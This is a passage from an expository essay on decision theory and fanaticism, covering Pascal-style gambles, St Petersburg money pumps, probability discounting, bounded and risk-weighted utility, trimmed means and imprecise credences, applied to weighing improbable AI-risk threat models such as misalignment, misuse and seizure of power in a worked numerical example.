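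He admits this is counterintuitive, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a chance of 1 in a million. He also assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it.

His first argument resembles the devil's trades. Its main premise is that some slightly lower probability is always acceptable in return for a large enough increase in value. He concedes that a critic could deny this premise without giving up much, so he adds other arguments.

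*Scale independence* is the principle that multiplying every outcome of two gambles by the same number doesn't change which is better. A critic violates it if they would give up one life for a one in a billion chance of saving 10^20 people, but would not give up 1,000 lives for the same chance, no matter how many people it might save. Multiplying the outcomes of the first trade by 1,000 produces a trade the critic refuses, 1,000 lives for a one in a billion chance of saving 10^23 people.

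The critic could become consistent by refusing to give up any benefit, however trivial, for a one in a billion chance. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as anyone likes, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson considers both positions absurd. The first seems easier to accept, since someone can agree that every life adds the same value and still become more cautious as the numbers grow.

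### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson relies most on arguments about people whom nobody can now affect. *Background independence* is the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two gambles doesn't change which is better. Without it, the choice between two AI safety measures might depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so an evaluator would have to research that before choosing.

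He combines this with *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost all decision theorists agree that the dominating option is better.

A simple case based on one of Russell's proofs shows how uncertainty about distant people can matter. An evaluator can save one life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of saving 11. Another galaxy contains between 0 and 10 happy people, and the evaluator cannot change that number. It is 0 if the gamble would succeed. If the gamble would fail, every number from 1 to 10 is equally likely, so each has an overall chance of 9 per cent. The table shows the total number of people saved or living in the other galaxy.

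| Option | Total of 1 | Each total from 2 to 10 | Total of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life for certain | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Take the gamble | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from the lowest total to the highest, so it stochastically dominates the alternative. The same construction works for a one in a million chance of saving 1,000,001 people, and for any smaller chance of saving correspondingly more people. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks the distant people are irrelevant to the choice must therefore accept positive fanaticism and prefer the gamble even if the other galaxy is empty.

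In Wilkinson's version, the distant events have no connection with the gamble, but the uncertainty about them is extremely wide. He uses the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which scholars know little. Suppose an evaluator rejects fanaticism but accepts background independence. Then there is some gamble that the evaluator does not rank above a guaranteed benefit on its own, but that stochastic dominance requires them to prefer while they are unsure how well people lived in the Indus Valley. Years of research could remove that uncertainty, but whatever the research found, background independence would then require the evaluator to judge the gamble no better than the guaranteed benefit. The evaluator knows this in advance and must still prefer the gamble now. Wilkinson finds this much harder to accept than fanaticism.

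Tarsney gives an example in which distant events do seem to matter. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one spacecraft to carry a few people to another star. One design works only if the universe is vast, in which case it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. The other works only if the universe is small, in which case it probably has no other intelligent life. The two theories are equally likely. Tarsney thinks people could reasonably prefer the second design, even at some extra sacrifice, because it makes a universe with no intelligent life much less likely. On this view, an evaluator may care about the whole world's prospects as well as the difference a choice makes.

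### Gambles better than all their prizes

In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the expected value is infinite although every prize is finite.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory has this problem even if it doesn't use expected value. For any payoff, a reckless theory implies that there is a second payoff so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. If the coin decides which of these payoffs someone receives, the gamble includes a quarter chance of the third, so it must be better than the second for certain. By the same reasoning,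 it is better than every other payoff it could give.

This violates another attractive principle, that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Given two separate but identical St Petersburg games, a player would trade any result of the first for a chance to play the second, yet the two games are equally good.

A threat model could have the same structure if there were no limit to the possible deaths. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of killing 2 million people, a 25% chance of killing 4 million, and so on without end. Someone who decides by expected deaths would accept any finite number of certain deaths to escape it, even a number so large that the danger would almost certainly kill far fewer people.

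Tarsney uses such gambles to build a *money pump*, a sequence of trades that is certain to leave someone worse off. It has three scales of St Petersburg-style prizes, low, middle and high, and on any given result the higher scale pays more. A fanatic first chooses between the high and middle scales, both of which depend on a blue coin. Someone who picks the high scale sees the prize and may then exchange it for an unplayed game on a green coin, with prizes on the low scale. The fanatic will always exchange, because that game is better than any single prize. The fanatic foresees that choosing the high scale means ending up with the low one, and so takes the middle scale. The result is certain to be worse than choosing the high scale and keeping the prize.

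A fanatic could reply that when the possible prizes have no limit, even a rational person must sometimes accept a worse result than necessary. Tarsney considers this the best reply, but he still counts the money pump as strong evidence against fanaticism.

Recklessness also gives infinite value priority over finite value, even when the infinite value is very unlikely. If a one in a trillion chance of some finite payoff is better than a certain utopia, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can spend their resources on an extremely good society or on searching for a way to achieve infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they became increasingly certain that it would fail.

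### Similar principles on both sides

Russell finds that the general principles behind these arguments for fanaticism count against it. One is *separability*, the idea that a prospect nobody can affect never changes which option is better. Suppose there are three lotteries for happy lives, W, X and Y. All three depend on when a fair coin first lands heads, and X and Y also depend on a second coin.

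| First heads on flip | W | X (second coin heads / tails) | Y (second coin heads / tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 / 7 | 7 / 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 / 15 | 15 / 1 |

W has a 1/2 chance of producing 2 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W is therefore better than either X or Y by stochastic dominance. By separability, getting W's prize both in this galaxy and in a distant one must then be better than getting X's prize here and Y's there. But the two combinations always give the same total: 4 if the first heads is on flip 1, 8 on flip 2, 16 on flip 3, and so on. So if only the total number of happy lives matters, stochastic dominance and separability cannot both be true.

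A defender of fanaticism can limit separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, as in the two-galaxy example. But the reason for accepting separability was that distant events seemed irrelevant, and Russell asks why that should depend on how many outcomes a gamble has.

Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley has a similar weakness. It relies on the principle that one option is not better than another if it would not be better no matter what you learned. Suppose a fanatic compares two independent St Petersburg-style games, the second with slightly larger prizes. Any prize the second game could pay would be worth less to the fanatic than a chance to play the first, so by this principle the second game is not better. But the second game is better by stochastic dominance. The two principles together therefore rule out fanaticism,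 though Wilkinson uses them to argue for it.

Here too, a weaker version of the principle, covering only questions with finitely many answers, supports the opposite conclusion. Together with background independence and a few further assumptions, it implies that positive or negative fanaticism is true. Russell finds neither side's case conclusive and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

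The philosopher Jacob Barrett, who defends what he calls moderation, argues that some arguments for fanaticism count against only the less plausible moderate theories, and that others raise problems fanatics face too. This is a good answer to Wilkinson's claim that rejecting fanaticism is the more absurd option. It is less help with the devil's trades, which are finite in number and involve only finite prizes.

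### The premise a critic must deny

The devil's argument doesn't rely on expected value or on multiplying probability by severity, the step that critics of the net risk score often blame. Replacing the score's formula is therefore not enough to escape the argument. Anyone who rejects fanaticism about catastrophes and keeps transitivity must deny that a large enough increase in a catastrophe's severity always outweighs a slight decrease in its probability.

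Denying this means accepting that, at some point, a slight fall in a catastrophe's probability outweighs any increase in its severity. If that point is a 1 per cent chance of 10 billion deaths, then a 0.999 per cent chance of 10^50 deaths would be no worse. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity, and find it at least as hard to accept for losses as for gains. Critics who cap how much severity counts, or who ignore small probabilities, have to accept some result of this kind.

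Rejecting fanaticism also does little to settle the worked example, because a critic who rejects every fanatical gamble would still have to weigh the training method's effect on misalignment against its effect on a permanent seizure of power.

### When a small credence in recklessness is enough

An evaluator who isn't sure whether recklessness is correct might weigh rival theories of value the way they weigh rival threat models. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can make the evaluator reckless even if they are almost certain that recklessness is wrong.

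Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 99.9 per cent in a theory on which no catastrophe counts for more than 10 billion deaths, and 0.1 per cent in one on which severity has no limit. For simplicity, assume that both theories measure severity in the same unit. A catastrophe that destroys 10^30 lives then counts for

0.999 × 10^10 + 0.001 × 10^30 ≈ 10^27.

The evaluator is almost certain that there is a limit, but in practice has only divided the stakes by a thousand.

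The general proof doesn't require a common unit. It assumes that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility and that the evaluator does too. It also assumes that the evaluator never prefers an option that every theory ranks as no better than the alternative, and that when all the theories rank an option at least as high and one ranks it higher, the evaluator prefers it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then shows that the evaluator's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions,

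u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

in which every weight is positive. If one of the functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, apart from unusual cases in which another theory exactly cancels it. However small the reckless theory's weight, a large enough payoff makes up for it.

People can avoid this result by following only the theory they find most credible, or by denying that uncertainty about values calls for any such rule. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that the result may be a reason to reject this way of combining theories. An evaluator who combines them this way can't escape fanaticism just by judging it very unlikely to be correct.

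### Tarsney's middle position

In recent work, Tarsney rejects both fanaticism and its general opposite. Fanaticism as defined so far concerns choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. Tarsney calls this *narrow* fanaticism and rejects it mainly because of the money pump. But people who work on AI risk rarely face that kind of choice, because humanity's survival is uncertain either way and a safety measure only shifts the odds. Someone who dislikes giving up guaranteed benefits for a tiny chance of a vast reward will presumably also dislike giving them up for a tiny improvement in the odds of one.

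Tarsney therefore considers *general anti-fanaticism*, the view that some certain improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes and the initial odds. He shows that this view leads people through a series of apparent improvements back to where they started. Suppose someone always prefers saving one life for certain to any one-in-a-thousand shift in probability, and there are 1,000 equally likely futures. The first trade saves one more person in every future but causes 1,000 more deaths in future 1. The person accepts, because the loss affects only one future in a thousand. The second trade is the same except that the loss falls in future 2. After 1,000 such trades, every future has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,000, so nothing has changed overall.

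A person with a lower threshold would be harder to exploit in practice, because completing the circle would take more trades. Tarsney still thinks avoiding circular preferences matters more than satisfying every intuition against fanaticism.

He permits a wide range of attitudes between the two extremes. A rational person may limit how much extreme outcomes count, provided that a better outcome always counts for more. The limit can be so high that the person follows expected value in every realistic decision, or low enough that they refuse many long shots. A rational person may also have no settled preference between some gambles and guaranteed benefits, as long as this doesn't lead them to end up with something worse than they could have had. It may therefore be rational to complete the devil's trades or to stop partway, but it is irrational to have no stopping point for any possible gamble.

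### Why expected value often still decides

Tarsney thinks rational people have less freedom in practice than this suggests, because uncertainty about things nobody can change can make a gamble stochastically dominant. Wilkinson presented this same effect as an absurdity. Nobody knows how many people and animals have ever lived, or whether their lives were good on the whole. If value adds up impartially across all of them, the uncertainty about the world's total value is at least on the order of billions of human lives.

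Tarsney finds a rough rule for gambles with very high stakes, which applies when there is enough uncertainty and extreme totals are not too improbable. Such a gamble dominates a guaranteed benefit if its chance of success is greater than the benefit divided by the width of the middle half of the uncertainty. If that width is a trillion lives, a one in a trillion chance of success is enough to match saving one life for certain.

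Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, about what it costs to save one life through an effective health charity. On an optimistic estimate, $100 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If humanity also has a 1 per cent chance of achieving most of its potential after surviving this century, the donor's $3,500 has about a 3.5 in a trillion chance of securing that future. On a much more conservative estimate, the chance is about 1.4 in a quadrillion. A threshold of one in a trillion falls between these two estimates. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very probably favour reducing existential risk.

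The argument fails for anyone who thinks that distant lives shouldn't affect a choice, or who doesn't add up value across all people and animals. It is also limited because, for any given amount of background uncertainty, some gambles are so unlikely to succeed that they don't dominate, and a rational person may refuse them.

The same rule gives a different answer to the comparison between misalignment and misuse. If the 225,000 expected deaths from misuse are treated as certain and the width is again a trillion lives, the training method's chance of preventing a takeover must exceed 225,000 in a trillion. Since the method lowers the chance of takeover by 2 points if the threat model is correct, the credence in that model must exceed about one in 89,000. Expected value alone required only one in nine billion when 10^17 lives were at stake. At credences between those two figures, on Tarsney's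 view, the evaluator may either approve the method or reject it.

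## Rules that limit the weight of improbable threat models

An evaluator who won't let a one-in-nine-billion danger outweigh 225,000 expected deaths needs a rule other than adding up harms weighted by their probability. Philosophers have proposed several. Each has drawbacks, because any rule must be reckless, timid or intransitive, but the rules differ in their drawbacks and in which dangers they leave out.

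### Ignoring small probabilities

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas name the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders of this idea, which Monton calls *Nicolausian discounting*. In the simplest version, the evaluator picks a threshold, say 0.1 per cent, and ignores every outcome less likely than that. This excludes any threat model below the threshold, however many lives it puts at stake.

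The result, however, depends on how finely the evaluator divides the danger into scenarios. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover that kills everyone. Listed as a single outcome, it contributes 80 million expected deaths. A more careful evaluator distinguishes five companies that might build the system and four ways it might escape control. That makes twenty scenarios, and if they are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.05 per cent. All twenty fall below the threshold, so this evaluator counts no expected deaths, although the danger has not changed.

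A fixed probability threshold can exclude any outcome if the possibilities are divided finely enough. No exact death toll between one million and 8 billion has a probability close to 0.1 per cent, so an evaluator who listed exact tolls would have to ignore them all. A relative threshold doesn't help much. If the evaluator ignores outcomes at least 1,000 times less likely than the likeliest one, the twenty scenarios are still excluded, because "no takeover" has a probability of 99 per cent. Ignoring the least likely outcomes up to a combined 0.1 per cent works better, since it removes only two of the twenty. But an evaluator could keep those two by dividing the safe futures into even less likely outcomes, which would then be ignored first.

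The evaluator also has to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. In the worked example, the credence in misalignment is 30 per cent, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 3 per cent, and the chance that the training method prevents one is 0.6 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the evaluator drops the misalignment entry only if the 0.6 per cent figure is the one compared.

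A rule that ignores small probabilities is risky when applied to one act at a time. Greaves and MacAskill's seat belt comparison used a 500-mile drive, which carries a one in a million risk of death. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that people drive 500 miles by driving one mile 500 times. Someone who ignores risks of around one in a billion could decide at the start of every mile that the belt isn't worth fastening.

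Someone who follows the rule may even turn down a safer model that costs nothing extra. If two AI models differ only in that one has a 0.05 per cent chance of taking over, an evaluator who ignores that chance has no reason to choose the other. Monton's version of the rule lets the evaluator use such differences to break ties. But if the safe model costs a pound more, the two are no longer tied, and this version implies that the evaluator should buy the dangerous one.

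### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas construct a more defensible version called *tail discounting*, though they don't endorse it. The evaluator ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the worst 0.1 per cent and the best 0.1 per cent of the total probability, and takes the expected value of the rest. The evaluator uses the parts set aside only to break ties.

Splitting takeover into twenty scenarios no longer matters, because all twenty kill 8 billion people. Together they fill the worst 1 per cent of the line, and the evaluator ignores only a tenth of that.

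Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and a safety measure would lower it by one in a million, to 9.9999 per cent. Tail discounting does not cancel this change, because it ignores only the extreme end of the probability distribution, and the measure acts at the 10 per cent mark, the boundary between extinction and survival. The measure still counts for about 8,000 expected lives, as it would without discounting.

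The same holds if the one in a million comes from a far-fetched threat model. As long as likelier dangers already put the risk of extinction well above 0.1 per cent, the rule gives full weight to removing the far-fetched one. The rule excludes an improbable threat model only if an outcome at least as bad as the one it describes is improbable from all causes combined. Everlasting torture might be that improbable, but on most experts' estimates extinction is not.

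However, if the total risk of extinction is 0.05 per cent, the evaluator sets all of it aside. Eliminating that risk would save 4 million expected lives, but the rule gives this weight only in a tie. An evaluator would therefore count 8,000 expected lives in a dangerous world but disregard 4 million in a safer one.

Stranger still, someone who follows the rule prefers a 0.0999 per cent chance that everyone dies to a 0.1001 per cent chance that one person does, because only the second chance is above the threshold. The rule also allows some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a threshold of 0.00001, for any guaranteed benefit there is a finite prize large enough to justify giving up the benefit for a 0.000011 chance of winning the prize.

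### Quantile discounting

Tarsney describes a rule, *quantile discounting*, that does cancel the one-in-a-million change. A *quantile* is the outcome a given distance along the line from worst to best, so the quantile at 50 per cent is the median outcome. The evaluator compares two options at every quantile. If option A is better over only a very short stretch of the line and option B is better over a sufficiently long one, the evaluator chooses B, no matter how much better A is on its stretch.

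Suppose the evaluator can either fund the safety measure or give one patient an extra year of good health before anything else happens. The safety measure gives a better outcome only between 9.9999 and 10 per cent, where it replaces extinction with survival. The treatment gives a slightly better outcome everywhere else. If the evaluator ignores stretches shorter than 0.1 per cent, they treat the patient, whether extinction would mean the loss of 8 billion lives or 10^52.

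This matches many people's intuitions, but it leads to the kind of circular preferences that made Tarsney reject general anti-fanaticism. Suppose an AI system initially poses no risk of extinction. Each of 2,000 updates gives one person an extra healthy year and adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk. The evaluator accepts every update because 0.05 per cent of the line is a short stretch. After the last update, extinction is certain, and people have gained 2,000 healthy years in total. Yet the evaluator also prefers the original system to this result, because the original system is better at every point on the line. Companies do release software in small updates, and the risks can add up in this way even if nobody is trying to exploit the company.

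### Bounded utility

An evaluator can leave probabilities alone and limit how much severity counts. For instance, a catastrophe that kills x people might count as

x × 10 billion / (x + 10 billion)

deaths. On this scale, 50 million deaths count as 49.75 million, 8 billion count as about 4.4 billion, and no catastrophe counts as more than 10 billion. With 10^17 lives at stake, the credence at which misalignment outweighs misuse rises from one in nine billion to about one in 900. The worked example keeps its sign, with a score of about −4.2 million, because the limit shrinks an AI takeover and a permanent seizure of power by the same factor.

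This scale makes an evaluator timid near its limit. They would rather face a 50 per cent chance of losing 10^52 lives than a 51 per cent chance of losing 10^17. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get, since an additional year of suffering doesn't seem any less bad just because many came before it.

The formula above limits the size of a loss. Decision theorists usually limit the utility of the whole outcome instead, which can make tiny reductions in extinction risk very valuable. Tarsney explains that if humanity will probably survive and flourish, the outcome's utility is probably already close to the upper limit, so saving one more person adds almost nothing. Preventing extinction, by contrast, raises utility most of the way to that limit.

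For example, let a future with N lives have a utility of N / (N + 10 billion). Extinction with no further lives has a utility of 0, and a future with 10^17 lives has a utility of almost exactly 1. One extra life adds about 10^−10 if there are no others, but only 10^−24 if there are 10^17. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10^−6 to expected utility.

If the risk is 10 per cent, one extra life for certain adds about 10^−11 on average, nearly all of it from the futures in which humanity dies out. The safety measure is therefore worth about 100,000 lives. At a risk of 0.01 per cent, it is worth about 100 million. Plain expected value would make it worth 100 billion lives in both cases, so the limit reduces the weight given to extinction. But it also implies that the safer the future looks, the more present lives an evaluator should give up for the same small reduction in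 risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe another odd result. The people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't rule out that an earlier generation forged them to hide its horrors. They can choose either a modest benefit for everyone alive if the records are true, or a similar benefit for a few people if the records are false. If total value has an upper limit, helping the few may be better, because a world with a good past has almost no room for improvement.

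### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates how good an outcome is from how much a person minds risk. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* of an option, as Beckstead and Thomas present it, is

Σ [r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)] × u(x),

where the sum covers every possible outcome x, and u(x) is its utility. The *risk function* r turns each probability into a weight. It must increase with the probability, from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the bracket is just the probability of x and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which puts more weight on the worse outcomes. A 50 per cent chance of saving 100 people, and otherwise nobody, then counts as 25 lives instead of 50.

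This caution raises the prize needed for positive fanaticism but doesn't prevent it. A chance p of a prize y has a value of r(p) × u(y). With r(p) = p², a one in a billion chance gets a weight of 10^−18, so the prize must exceed 10^18 lives before it beats saving one person for certain. An expected value maximiser would take the gamble for any prize above a billion lives. Pascal's mugger can still succeed by promising more, unless u has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas add that nobody could defend such a limit as caution, since r already represents the person's attitude to risk in Buchak's theory.

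Where the unlikely outcome is a catastrophe, caution has the opposite effect. If there is a chance p of losing L lives and otherwise nothing happens, the formula gives

−[1 − r(1 − p)] × L.

With r(p) = p² and a small p, this is about −2pL. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10^17 lives then counts as 200 million deaths instead of 100 million, so the cautious evaluator gives the far-fetched threat model twice its usual weight. A risk function that favours gambling could reduce the weight, but never to zero, because r must increase with every increase in probability. A large enough improbable loss would therefore still outweigh any certain loss.

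Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can also count against human survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected value of +40. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is −100 × 0.51 + 100 × 0.49, or −2, so extinction ranks higher. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that theories sensitive to risk sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. An evaluator who adopted such a theory to keep improbable threat models from dominating the sum might therefore end up favouring extinction.

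### Trimmed means and medians

Statisticians often protect an average from outliers by dropping the most extreme values. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an agent that is unsure which moral theory is correct. In its example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has a 50 per cent chance of containing four. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a theory of strict duties, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000.

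The averages, weighted by credence, are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory it almost entirely rejects. With a *trimmed mean*, it would instead rank each room's scores, drop the highest and lowest up to a set share of the credence at each end, and average the rest. If that share is 10 per cent, only the utilitarian scores remain and the robot goes left. It also goes left if it uses the *weighted median*, which is the score with no more than half the credence on either side.

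Szabo and colleagues prove that under the ordinary average, theories can determine the choice no matter how little credence they have. Trimming prevents this for theories whose combined credence is no larger than the share trimmed from each end. The median prevents it for theories whose combined credence is less than half.

Their results concern moral theories, which judge a whole action, so applying them to threat models, which each cover a single pathway, is an adaptation. Their method also requires credences that add up to 1, so the evaluator has to divide each credence in the worked example by the total of 1.7.

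| Threat model | Rescaled credence | Change in expected deaths if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.18 | −160 million |
| Misuse | 0.53 | +250,000 |
| Permanent seizure of power | 0.29 | +80 million |

The weighted median is +250,000 deaths, so the training method increases risk by this rule, although it reduces risk by the sum. The sign of a trimmed mean depends on how much is trimmed. Trimming 10 per cent from each end removes nothing and gives −4.6 million. Trimming 20 per cent removes misalignment but leaves the seizure of power, which gives about +24 million.

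The reversal also occurs without rescaling the credences. The evaluator could apply the median to the eight combinations of correct and incorrect threat models, whose credences already add up to 1. If the threat models are independent, the median is again +250,000. The method reduces deaths only in the four combinations where misalignment is correct, and these have a total credence of 0.3. To approve the method, the evaluator would need a credence in misalignment above 50 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent under the sum.

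Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this insensitivity to stakes may be a serious drawback. Once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the median. In the table, misuse has 53 per cent, so the median would stay at +250,000 even if the training method were certain to prevent human extinction wherever the misalignment model is correct. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise. But both 10 and 20 per cent could count as moderate, and they give opposite verdicts on the training method.

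### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

Tarsney once proposed stochastic dominance as a complete theory of choice, under which an option is permissible unless another option dominates it. On its own, the theory rules out little. It doesn't require someone to prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51 per cent chance of saving ten. It rules out much more for someone who cares about the total value in the universe and is unsure how much there is.

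A gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one dominates doing nothing for someone who is very unsure how many lives the universe contains. For any total number of lives, success brings the universe up to that total if it would otherwise have been one or two lives short. Failure takes the universe below that total only if it would otherwise have matched it exactly. The gamble therefore helps from two starting points and hurts from one. Someone that unsure would find all three starting points about equally likely, so for them the gamble raises the chance of reaching every total.

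Tarsney calculates how closely stochastic dominance follows expected value for a person who is 95 per cent sure of the total to within 500 lives. The gamble has a 50 per cent chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. Expected value favours the gamble if the chance of saving two is above 25 per cent, and stochastic dominance requires it above 25.2 per cent. If success would save 2,000 people, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.3 per cent. The person may therefore refuse this second gamble until it is twelve times as likely to succeed as expected value requires.

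Stochastic dominance agrees with expected value most closely when the stakes are small compared with the background uncertainty. Suppose that uncertainty has the same shape as in Tarsney's calculation and its middle half spans a trillion lives. Totals within 8 billion lives of each other then differ in probability by only about 1 per cent. If no two catastrophes in the worked example occur together, that difference is easily small enough for using the training method to dominate rejecting it, so stochastic dominance supports the same verdict as the sum.

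Stochastic dominance and expected value diverge when a small probability carries stakes far larger than the uncertainty. If that uncertainty has a spread of a trillion lives, a gamble needs roughly a one in a trillion chance of success to dominate saving one life. Raising the prize from 10^17 lives to 10^52 barely lowers the required probability, because both numbers are far larger than a trillion. Tarsney gives the example of a person who could avoid restaurants forever in case they are carrying an undetected pathogen capable of ending humanity. Under stochastic dominance, the person may refuse this precaution, although expected value might require it.

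The freedom to ignore an improbable threat model depends on facts unrelated to AI. Part of the uncertainty comes from the size of the universe, which has no known upper limit. If astronomers gave people reason to be less sure of the total, the probability required for action would fall, and an evaluator might have to act on a threat model they could previously ignore.

### The seven rules compared

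| Rule | Treatment of an extinction threat model with a very low credence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | Removes it | Likelier dangers also vanish when the evaluator splits them into small scenarios |
| Tail discounting | Removes it only if the total risk of extinction is below the threshold | Near the threshold, a chance of extinction can rank above a slightly larger chance of one death |
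| Quantile discounting | Removes it when the alternative is slightly better almost everywhere | Circular preferences |
| Bounded utility | Limits the stakes but not the effect of its probability | Tiny reductions in extinction risk can still outweigh many certain lives |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Can increase its weight, and never removes it | Remains reckless unless utility has a limit, and can favour extinction |
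| Trimmed mean or median | Removes it | The median disregards all other threat models once one has more than half the credence |
| Stochastic dominance | Lets the evaluator ignore it if the chance of making a difference is small enough | Leaves some choices open, and depends on uncertainty about the rest of the universe |

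## When credences are ranges instead of single numbers

Most of the rules that limit improbable threat models still require a probability for each threat model, which an evaluator may be unable to give. Even if such credences are well defined, the evidence about misalignment may support no estimate narrower than "between 5 and 60 per cent". An *imprecise credence* represents this state of belief with a set or range of probabilities instead of one number.

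The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Every member has an exact credence in every claim, and the person holds only the views on which all the members agree. If the members' credences in the misalignment threat model range from 0.05 to 0.6, the person is sure that it has more than a 1 in 50 chance of being right, but has no opinion on whether it is more likely than heads on a fair coin.

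### The case for imprecise credences

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences but gives an example that makes them tempting. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste, such as 54 per cent, seems arbitrary, because there are no statistics on such bags and a cleverer person with the same evidence would be no better placed to give one.

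The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one answer over another, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. If a coin has landed heads in about 50 of 100 tosses, there is plenty of evidence for a credence of 0.5. If nobody has ever tossed the coin and it may be biased either way, the evidence is just as balanced but has no weight. A single credence of 0.5 represents both states of belief identically. Joyce would keep 0.5 for the tested coin and use the whole range from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

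Defenders of exact credences reply that the difference between the two coins shows in how people respond to new evidence. If the next toss lands heads, a credence based on a hundred tosses hardly changes, but a credence about an untested coin changes a lot. This is true, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin, since an exact credence of 0.5 for each coin makes the two bets equally good.

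A person with an exact credence also can't decline to judge a bet. If one side has an expected value of −£3, the other has +£3, so they will always find at least one side acceptable. Someone whose credence is a range can refuse both.

A set of credences can also preserve a disagreement that averaging distorts. For example, two experts might both think the misalignment and seizure-of-power models are independent, but one gives each model a credence of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their credences gives 1/2 for each model and 5/18 (about 28 per cent) for both being correct. If the models were independent, the chance of both being correct would be 25 per cent, so the averaged credences imply a link between the two threats that neither expert believes exists.

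### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that is hard to explain with exact credences. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. When the options are "not red" and "not blue", many of the same people bet on "not red".

No exact credences fit both choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red must think red is more likely than blue. But if they also prefer to bet on "not red", they must think blue and yellow together are more likely than red and yellow together, and therefore that blue is more likely than red.

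| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Not blue | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

People who judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning will choose red and then "not red", the two bets whose chances they know.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest another explanation, that people suspect that whoever offers the bet has some advantage, and a person with exact credences could suspect that too. Some experiments have found that the pattern is less common than most researchers assume. The urn example therefore shows that a range can make sense of a common preference, but not that rational people must have ranges.

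### The net risk score across a range

Let the credence in misalignment, c, run from 0.05 to 0.6, and keep the other figures in the worked example. The net risk score is then

40.225 million − c × 160 million.

The change in expected deaths runs from +32.2 million to −55.8 million and changes sign at a credence of about 0.25. The table also gives total expected deaths, assuming that if the misalignment model is correct, the chance of catastrophe without the training method is 10 per cent. These totals leave out the existing risks of misuse and seizure of power, which add the same amount with or without the method.

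| Credence in misalignment | Expected deaths without the method | Expected deaths with the method | Net risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 million | 72.2 million | +32.2 million |
| 0.6 | 480 million | 424.2 million | −55.8 million |

Using the midpoint of the range, 0.325, gives a score of −11.8 million, but it treats 0.325 as the evaluator's credence. The evaluator used a range because the evidence was not enough to justify any single number.

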